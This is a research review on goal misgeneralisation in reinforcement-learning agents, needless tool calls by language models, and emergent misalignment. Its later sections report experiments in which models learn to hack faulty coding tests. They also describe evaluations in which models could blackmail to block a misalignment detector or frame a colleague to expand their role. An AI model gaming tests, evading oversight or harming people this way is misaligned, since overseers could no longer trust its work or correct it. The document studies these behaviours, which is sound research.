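### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles, and earns the game's only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the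 end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. The reward function was correct, since only reaching the coin earned reward. But the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so running right earned as much as chasing the coin. In the new levels, running right could mean missing the coin, so the behaviour had over-generalised.

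One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is seeking some reward, or that it is following an arbitrary policy. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was seeking a goal, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation is usually impractical in larger environments.

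Counting how often an agent gets the coin is simpler, but an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end collected the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, 59% would look like partial success.

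Langosco and colleagues tested agents with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases. A theory of how value estimates spread, such as the linear model, could therefore predict the critic's estimates correctly but still mispredict the agent's behaviour.

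### How much contrast an agent needs

Levels with the coin away from its usual place provide contrast experience, because agents earn less there by running past the coin than by collecting it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test.

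Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and these agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training may not remove a wrong goal if few levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may leave the wrong goal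 in place. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

They then trained agents in three grid worlds with different values of $\alpha$. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent this.

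The third world also required about 10%. It is a version of an earlier task from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent collects keys and earns reward by opening chests with them. Keys are scarce in training, so collecting every key helps the agent earn more reward. When keys were plentiful, Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. This resembles the needless searching of Tang and colleagues' model, because in both cases the agent repeats a step that used to help it earn the reward.

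Designers can also make the rare levels more common in training by choosing levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret exactly in the levels where pursuing that goal lowers its return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. They prove that an agent whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst possible mix of levels is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any other mix. All of these methods worked in the corner maze when only 1% of levels were informative.

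But these methods depend on a good estimate of regret. One method did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests when it treated the agent's highest score so far in a level as the highest possible. Agents rarely score well by chance when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated their regret. When it used the exact highest possible score instead, the method worked in all three worlds, even when only 0.001% of levels were informative.

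Measuring regret would not have helped to find the needless searches by Tang and colleagues' model, because those searches left its return unchanged and so created no regret.

All these studies trained a separate agent for each amount of contrast. They show how widely a behaviour had spread by the end of training, but don't follow a single agent as its behaviour narrows.

### Choosing between colour and shape

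When several features occur together with reward, the agent's later behaviour depends on which it learned to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. Their agents saw an 8×8 maze as an image and learned to walk to an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

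Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one on each object, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. To fit a predictive model, they trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. The training sequences for these 190 could also include a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

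Each test maze contained two objects. With one extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent was tested on every pair 100 times, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in the agents' training determined how they should choose between a new pair of objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices on the rest. In the larger set, the agents more often chose the object with the higher score in 89.73% of these remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, so their preferences were fairly consistent.

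On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem and the line. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. But preferences varied between agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Whether colour or shape matters more seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes on offer.

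### What a second stage of training changes

Brown and Young found that agents' earlier preferences persisted after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents when they were compared with agents whose training differed only in the feature of interest. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

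This persistence does not show that the agents resisted narrowing. Without distractors, an agent in its second stage never met its old goal, so it could not learn that walking there no longer earned a reward. Pavlov's dogs stopped responding to a similar tone after hearing it without food, and these agents had no such experience. Training with a distractor would provide some, because walking to a worthless object wastes steps, but Brown and Young left those agents out of this analysis.

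The first stage could also prevent the agent from learning a new preference. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red even more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. This looks like the blocking that Rescorla and Wagner set out to explain, since the agent already walked to red objects and so had less to gain from learning about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation, because performance often dropped when the goal changed, but in some runs where the new goal shared a feature that the agent already pursued, it did not.

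The order of training matters when two goals share a feature. A cross often ended up with a much lower score if it was in the second goal than if it was in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. They call the method latent policy gradients. It gives each object the value

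$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, and $w$ is a set of ten numbers, the latent variables, that change during training. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and sets how strongly each feature affects learning. In a maze with only that object, the predicted chance of reaching it is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

Simulated training raises this chance for the goal. A term of weight $\tau$ rewards some remaining uncertainty, so the goal's value stops rising at $1/\tau$. By then the latent variables have changed to

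$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi$$

All the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, called a hyperplane. This step moves $w$ to the nearest point on that surface, which is called a projection. The second stage starts where the first ended and projects $w$ onto the hyperplane for the second goal. Each projection changes $w$ in only one direction, so much of what the agent learned in the first stage remains.

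The value of another object, with features $\phi'$, changes by the fraction

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^T\phi}{\phi \cdot SS^T\phi}$$

of the change in the goal's value. This is the overlap ratio from the linear model, except that features now count according to their strength.

The fitted numbers show how the model reproduces persistence, blocking and the effect of order. The table lists the values the two formulas give if all latent variables start at zero (the fitted starting value is slightly negative). A value of 1.43 means the agent has an 81% chance of reaching an object that is alone in the maze.

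| Object | Trained on red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

After training on the red cross alone, the blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value and the red diamond has 29%, because the cross shape contributes more to the value than the colour red. If the agent trains on the red diamond first, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 when training on it starts. It needs to gain only 0.83 more, so the blue cross gains less. The red diamond's value continues to rise during this second stage, although the agent sees no red diamonds in it.

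Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Their model scored 0.151 and random guessing 0.368. No model that adds up the values of separate features could have scored below 0.125. Their model did almost as well on training sequences held out from the fitting, scoring 0.153. When fitted only to one-stage agents, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than chance, scoring 0.185 against 0.378 for random guessing.

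A version of the model that used only the last training stage scored 0.204 (lower is better), so earlier training clearly matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, nearly as good as the full model. Order can make a large difference for particular pairs of goals, as the table shows, but it accounts for little of the variation across all agents.

The preference for shape may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They link the preference to a known bias of convolutional networks, which process images in small patches. They also trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected individual cases, although the patterns hold across many agents. The model assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, which suits these objects better than it would most real tasks.

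The main limitation of these experiments for studying widening and narrowing is that they tested preferences only at the end of each stage. Training copies of a one-stage agent for a second stage can give two measurements of the same line of training. But the tests would miss an agent that pursued every object halfway through a stage and became more selective by the end.

### Overfitting

The agents in the coin and maze experiments remained skilled in new levels even when they pursued the wrong goal, whereas an overfitted agent loses the skill itself. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes earlier agents that trained on generated mazes and memorised a large number of them. Langosco and colleagues argue that varied training levels are a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because agents without that variety tend to memorise simple sequences of actions.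 Adding levels to fix overfitting may therefore produce an agent that is better at pursuing the wrong goal, unless the right and wrong goals call for different actions in some of the new levels.

Temporal-difference learning may also encourage agents to memorise. It trains an agent's value estimate for a state towards the reward received plus the agent's own estimate for the next state. Early in training, these estimates are mostly wrong and may differ sharply between similar states. To fit them, a network has to treat similar states separately, which reduces interference between those states.

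Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, attributes deep reinforcement learning agents' tendency to memorise to the unstructured targets they learn from early in training. It reports that networks first trained on a rapidly varying function later interpolated poorly between training points when they learned a value function. As a remedy, it proposes distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce what the first has learned, so that the second can skip the misleading early targets.

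Low interference should limit the spread of both wanted and unwanted behaviours. If Lyle's explanation is right, an agent that stops showing a behaviour in new states may simply have lost some of its ability to generalise. Testing a useful skill in the same states would help to show whether this has happened.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked overfitting during training on four simulated machines, including a pole to balance and a one-legged hopper. Each agent trained with one setting of the physics and was tested on 100 others, with properties such as mass, friction or gravity scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times the normal value. Test returns rose early, then stopped improving or became unstable, while performance in the training setting stayed well above them. Narrowing requires a drop in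 performance outside the training context, so a stall does not count, though someone who looked only at the gap between training and test performance could mistake it for narrowing.

The researchers then tuned the reward to improve performance outside the training setting. They added a weighted sum of the machine's state and the agent's action to the original reward. In each round, an evolutionary search trained one agent with each of 60 sets of weights, scored the agents by the original reward in 25 validation settings, and moved towards the better weights. The best agent became the starting point for the next round. This method is meant to change which policy is best in the training setting, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

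The table gives the average test return over five trials. Domain randomisation, the comparison method, trains directly on both the original setting and the validation settings.

| Task | Original reward | Tuned shaping | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

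Tuned shaping beat the original reward on all four tasks, although the half-cheetah results varied a great deal between trials. It also performed well on most tasks when one physical property went beyond the range used for tuning, but returns dropped sharply when two did.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the shaping. Each round kept the best of 60 agents on the validation settings, which could raise test returns even if the reward never changed. The search also used up to 490 million training steps after the first 30 million, while the agents with the original reward stopped at 30 million because their performance had levelled off. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem and propose running the same search with a fixed reward to separate the effect of selection from that of shaping.

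## Experiments on language models that learn to use tools

In the maze experiments, the researchers placed the goal themselves, so they knew when an agent had gone to the wrong object. Unnecessary tool calls by a language model are harder to identify. A model that runs a Python program to solve a maths problem might have been able to solve it without the program. Researchers can test this by taking the tool away and asking the same question again.

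### Estimating whether a call is necessary

A tool is necessary for a question to the extent that the model does better with it than without it:

$$\Delta(q) = P(\text{correct}\mid q,\text{tool}) - P(\text{correct}\mid q,\text{no tool})$$

If $\Delta(q)$ is zero or negative, tool calls on that question are unnecessary. A small model may need a tool for a question that a large one can answer alone, so an estimate of $\Delta(q)$ applies only to the model that produced it.

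Zeng and colleagues estimated the second probability from repeated attempts. They classed a maths problem as simple for a model if it solved the problem without tools in at least four of eight attempts. This is a rough test, since a problem that the model solves 40% of the time has a 41% chance of passing as simple. They also used the same eight attempts as the baseline for measuring the effect of tools. Some problems counted as simple only by chance, and the model's accuracy on them would probably have dropped on a second test even without tools. This exaggerates the apparent harm of tools on simple problems, but it can't explain the largest drops, such as 49 percentage points for one small Llama model.

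A second analysis used 1,024 attempts per problem, which cut the sampling error to about 1.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, still made an average of 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools.

Running so many attempts during training would take a lot of compute. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use an outside judge in *Spurious Tool Use*. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, is given the question and the call and judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. This takes little enough compute to do for every call, but the judgment is about a hypothetical competent model, not the one in training. The judge could mark a search for a well-known fact as needless even if the model in training has to look it up.

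### Rewarding only the final answer

Suppose a correct answer is worth $R$ and each unit of cost lowers the reward by $\lambda$. Zeng and colleagues show that using the tool then pays only if

$$\Delta(q) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of using it. A reward for correct final answers alone sets $\lambda$ to zero. A call then pays even if it raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, and a call that adds nothing loses nothing.

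To see what such a reward does, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve maths problems with Python. The models first imitated examples of tool use and then went through reinforcement learning. During the second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 Python calls per validation problem. These problems came from AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students.

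The model may need Python for AIME problems, so this rise alone doesn't show over-generalisation. Zeng and colleagues compare the number of calls with an upper limit for reasonable use, based on the largest number of calls in the model's correct attempts before reinforcement learning. The trained models exceeded this limit. But the limit comes only from problems the weaker, earlier model could solve, and harder ones may take more calls.

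GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a better test. The table shows the number of tool calls per problem before training, after training with the outcome-only reward, and after further training with a penalty for each call.

| | GSM8K (easy) | AIME 2024 (hard) | AIME 2025 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 7B, outcome-only reward | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
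| 7B, then call penalty | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 32B, before training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 32B, outcome-only reward | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 32B, then call penalty | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With the outcome-only reward, the smaller model also made more calls on easy problems, but the increase was only about a seventh of that on hard ones. The larger model made fewer calls on easy problems and more than twice as many on hard ones, so it became more selective without any penalty. That result may not be repeatable, because another 32-billion-parameter model trained by the same recipe made 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem. The trained models had also gone through an imitation stage that the untrained models had not, so the reward may not have caused all of the change.

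### A penalty on every call

Few studies follow the same models from a rise in calls to a fall, as the last stage in the table does. Zeng and colleagues continued training the models, deducting 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell by more than 80% on GSM8K and by 49% and 71% on the two AIME sets. Its final call rate was below the original rate on GSM8K but still above it on AIME. Its use of Python had therefore narrowed, although calls fell on every set.

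Accuracy stayed at 92% on GSM8K, fell from 40.0% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and rose slightly on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these changes are too small to show whether the model stopped making any tool calls it needed.

A fixed penalty had made training collapse in Tang and colleagues' experiment. This penalty may have worked better because it was small compared with the reward for a correct answer. Before the penalty, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer with the maximum of 16 calls still earned 0.2. The penalty still discouraged calls that barely helped. If a model had an 80% chance of success without a call, its first call had to raise that chance above 82% to increase the expected reward.

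Zeng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used easy problems from the GSM8K training set and paired preferred correct answers that used at most one tool call with rejected correct answers that used many. In ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, the average number of calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K and from 3.1 to 1.2 on AIME 2024, although the preference data contained no AIME problems. A learned tendency to avoid calls can therefore generalise, as a tendency to make them can. ReTool-32B's accuracy rose on both sets. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 33% on AIME 2024 but rose on AIME 2025.

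### Searches triggered by an irrelevant label

Yang and colleagues found clearer evidence of tool calls spreading to problems where they are useless. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems suited to Python. In one run, every factual question, but no maths problem, began with a label that looked like an entry in a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer.

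After 30 training steps, the researchers put the same label on maths problems. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the model's search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. Before training, the rates were 0.1% and 0% respectively. A test using only unlabelled maths problems would have suggested that the model had learned when to search, even though its searching depended partly on the label.

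The researchers then varied how reliably a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, indicated a factual question. When only factual questions had the cue in training, adding it to maths problems raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, and zero when 70% were. The other examples provided contrast experience, because they showed the cue on problems where search didn't help. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

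Cues that suggested programming, such as a Python notebook header, did not have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues added them to the maths problems in training, the model did not run much more Python on factual questions. They suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. A simpler possibility is that training barely increased the use of Python on maths problems, so there was little new behaviour to spread. Because the experiment used only two tools, it can't separate the effect of the model's skill with each tool from the effects of other differences between them.

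In further runs, each call that the judge labelled needless reduced the reward by 0.5, so two such calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer. The search rate on maths problems with a cue was then at most 0.3%, and accuracy did not fall. But Yang and colleagues report the effect of the penalty only on maths problems, so the model may have learned when search is useful, or it may have stopped searching on factual questions as well. The penalty also applied from the start of training, so these runs show that it can prevent searches from spreading but do not test whether it can reverse the spread.

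### A penalty that depends on difficulty

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, tried to penalise calls mainly on questions that the model could answer without them. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts at each question in training and forbids tools in at least two. It multiplies the reward of each attempt that used a tool by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls in this attempt, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeds without a tool and another succeeds with one call. If 14 of the 16 attempts are correct, the attempt with a call keeps 45% of its reward. If only two are correct, it keeps 92%.

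This protects exploration on hard questions, but a lucky guess can make a tool look unnecessary. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly without the tool, there is a 51% chance that at least one of two tool-free attempts will succeed. When one does, EAPO penalises tool calls on that question, even if the tool would raise the chance of success to 90%.

Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with GRPO on nine benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. EAPO made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls and improved average scores by 7% to 10%. The pattern of calls across individual benchmarks looks less favourable. The table shows calls per question for the 7-billion-parameter model.

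| | Score without tools | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Average of five maths benchmarks | 52.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average of four factual benchmarks | 12.2 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

Almost all of EAPO's reduction in tool calls came from factual questions that require several steps, where the model does badly without search. On GSM8K, the model still ran Python about once per problem, although it could solve nine in ten problems without it. Similarly, when only the penalty was removed from EAPO, calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49 on one factual benchmark but only from 1.03 to 1.06 on a maths benchmark.

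One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came from a prompt that forbade tools, so the model may have learned to work without them only when told to. The experiments don't test this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks are mostly hard problems and that testing for tool abuse requires questions ranging from easy to hard. The tests also used the same two tools, search and Python, that the model was trained with, so they don't show whether restraint would extend to a new tool.

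### Rewarding calls only where they help

An outcome-only reward can also eliminate tool use. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to inspect images by writing code that could crop them, read text or count objects. Without a specific reward for using tools, the model's tool calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. Mao and colleagues explain that answering directly was safer because code can fail to run or return nothing useful. The effect of an outcome-only reward therefore depends partly on how well the model can use the tool at the start.

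A uniform bonus of 0.2 for every correct answer that used a tool kept the calls going, but many were pointless, such as displaying the same image again. Mao and colleagues instead sorted the training questions by whether a tool seemed to help. They first made 16 attempts at each question without tools. If at most eight succeeded, they made eight more attempts in which the model could choose whether to use tools. This gave three groups:

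- 8,460 questions had at least two correct attempts with a tool and at most one without. Using a tool successfully on these earned a bonus of 0.5.
- 6,481 questions had exactly one correct attempt with a tool and earned a bonus of 0.2.
- 9,980 questions had between nine and 15 correct answers in the first 16 attempts and earned no bonus for tool use.

The sorting can classify a question as needing a tool when the model only calls the tool out of habit. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever one is available but succeeds half the time with or without it. It may succeed in eight of its first 16 attempts, then in four of the eight attempts with tools available, having called a tool in all four. The question then receives the largest bonus, although the tool makes no difference. The groups also stayed fixed during training, although the model's need for tools could change.

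The method beat the uniform bonus on all nine benchmarks, including those that supplied no training questions, by up to 18 percentage points. Tool use also became specialised by task. The model used the counting tool on every question in a counting benchmark, where its average error fell from 44.7 to 11.6. On a text-reading benchmark, it called the text reader on 84% of questions. Many of these calls were probably needless, since the original model already scored 81.9 there and the trained one scored 85.1. Mao and colleagues report call rates by benchmark, not by whether each question needed a tool, so their results show that the model matched tools to kinds of task but not that it stopped using them on questions it could answer alone.

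### Fewer harmful calls

A model can get better results with tools without becoming more selective about calling them. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed two vision models as they trained with a tool for cropping and enlarging images. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

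For each checkpoint they separated questions that the model answered correctly without the tool from those it got wrong. A call does harm if it leads to a wrong answer on a question the model could answer without it. The share of all questions where this happens is

$$P(\text{solved})\times P(\text{call}\mid\text{solved})\times P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{call},\text{solved})$$

where "solved" means correct without the tool. The middle factor measures how often the model makes needless calls. The last measures how often such calls spoil the answer, and it fell steadily in both models. Total harm can therefore fall even if the model makes just as many needless calls as before.

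Most of the improvement did not depend on the tool. Training the same models without the tool raised their tool-free accuracy to almost the same level, 64.4% against 63.6% for one model and 67.8% against 68.1% for the other.

The models made little progress in using the tool on questions they still could not answer without it. Ma and colleagues examined questions that one model got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with the tool available. In a sample of 100 cases where the model had not called the tool, they judged that it should have done so in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong part of the image 52 times, and 37 times it had the right part but still answered incorrectly. A simple bonus for calling the tool mainly changed how often the models called it and did not produce lasting improvement on these hard questions.

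## Experiments on language models trained on one narrow behaviour

In other experiments, researchers train a language model to do one narrow thing and then find changes that look quite different from it, whereas a needless search is easy to recognise as the behaviour that earned reward elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, both earn 3 if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. The model faced a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

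Jiao and colleagues then gave the model three tests outside that game: the Dictator Game (in which one player decides how to split a sum of money), a measure of how much weight it gives other people's payoffs relative to its own, and a narcissism questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. But we can't tell from a comparison with the untrained model how much of this change came from learning to defect. A second model, trained in the same way against an opponent that punishes defection, would be a stronger control.

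Whether the behaviour widened depends on how one describes it. The Dictator Game has no option to defect, so "defecting" can't spread to it, but "taking the larger payoff" can. The spread ratio requires measuring the same behaviour in two contexts, so calculating it for results like these requires choosing a description of the behaviour first.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to Dubiński and colleagues, these models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

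A control experiment suggests that the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, training on the same code did not make models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The misalignment was also stronger when prompts were closer to the training context. GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers made their prompts resemble coding tasks.

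In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same topic as the training data or to prompts with the same task. They built 12 sets of harmful answers by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on one set at a time, and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice should be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical texts.

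Part of this pattern may come from the test prompts. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful. Askin and colleagues found less misalignment on prompts that a judge model had rated as leaving less room for such answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical answers vary substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, and that these scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

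### Misalignment after reward hacking

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether reward can produce a similar effect, following an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could still earn reward by exploiting flaws in how the tests ran, which the system prompt hinted at. Training used GRPO for 24 steps, with five runs per condition. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so on nearly every attempt.

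Jose and Stastny measured misalignment in three ways:

- An automated auditor put the model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the transcripts on eight measures, such as deceiving the user without being asked to.
- In a blackmail test, the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misalignment, and had information it could use for blackmail to stop this.
- In a trading test, the model worked as an assistant at a firm and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

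The overall score is the average of the auditor's eight measures and the rates of misconduct in the other two tests. It rose as the models started to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase. Those runs may have differed in other ways, so a separate control, in which the researchers closed the loopholes before training, is more informative. The models in this control were less misaligned than the reward hackers.

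The increase was modest, with the five reward-hacking runs scoring between 0.25 and 0.36 overall, compared with about 0.24 before training. Without the blackmail test, which critics have called unrealistic, the average rose from 0.265 to 0.298. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, also trained other open-weight models to hack, but found wider misalignment only inconsistently.

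These experiments show widening, though again across different behaviours. They were unlikely to show a later narrowing, because all 103 problems had faulty tests and the model never trained on sound tests, where honest work would have earned more than hacking. GRPO also stops changing the model once every attempt is a successful hack. In a later set of runs, Jose and Stastny found that misalignment stayed level from that point to the end of training.

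### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts either label an unwanted behaviour as acceptable or contain a direct request for it. *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the papers that introduced the method, gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

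Jose and Stastny added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the system prompt during training. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompting, known as inoculation, and a prompt that asked the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment. However, their experiment is weak evidence against inoculation because they had only one run per prompt, and low misalignment rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret, as was acknowledged in a reply to a reader of their post.

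Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting does not depend on what the prompt means. If the same sentence appears in every training example, the model may tie whatever it learns to that sentence and then show less of the behaviour when tested without it.

The linear model from the theory section can illustrate both effects. Suppose training teaches a behaviour in context A, and context B shares one of A's two features. The prompt is a third feature, and its starting weight is how strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. The table gives the behaviour's value in B after training has raised its value in A to 1.

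| Prompt used in training | Value in B without the prompt | Value in B with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – |
| Irrelevant, starting weight 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inoculation, starting weight 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

An irrelevant prompt receives a third of the credit, which leaves less for the feature that A shares with B. The inoculation prompt already predicts most of the behaviour before training, so the remaining error is small and hardly changes the other weights, as in blocking. A useful trait that the inoculation prompt does not bring out would behave as in the middle row, so the prompt would partly confine that trait too.

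Riché and Warncke repeated seven published set-ups with supervised fine-tuning, and their results are consistent with much of this. In several set-ups, irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, also reduced the spread of trained traits, sometimes as much as an inoculation prompt did. But in a set-up with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. A fixed inoculation prompt often reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rephrasings instead usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also restored the unwanted one.

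Riché and Warncke point out another confound. If the prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the model has almost nothing left to learn, so all learning stops. Reinforcement learning could have a similar problem, because if the prompt makes the model hack in nearly every attempt from the start, GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.
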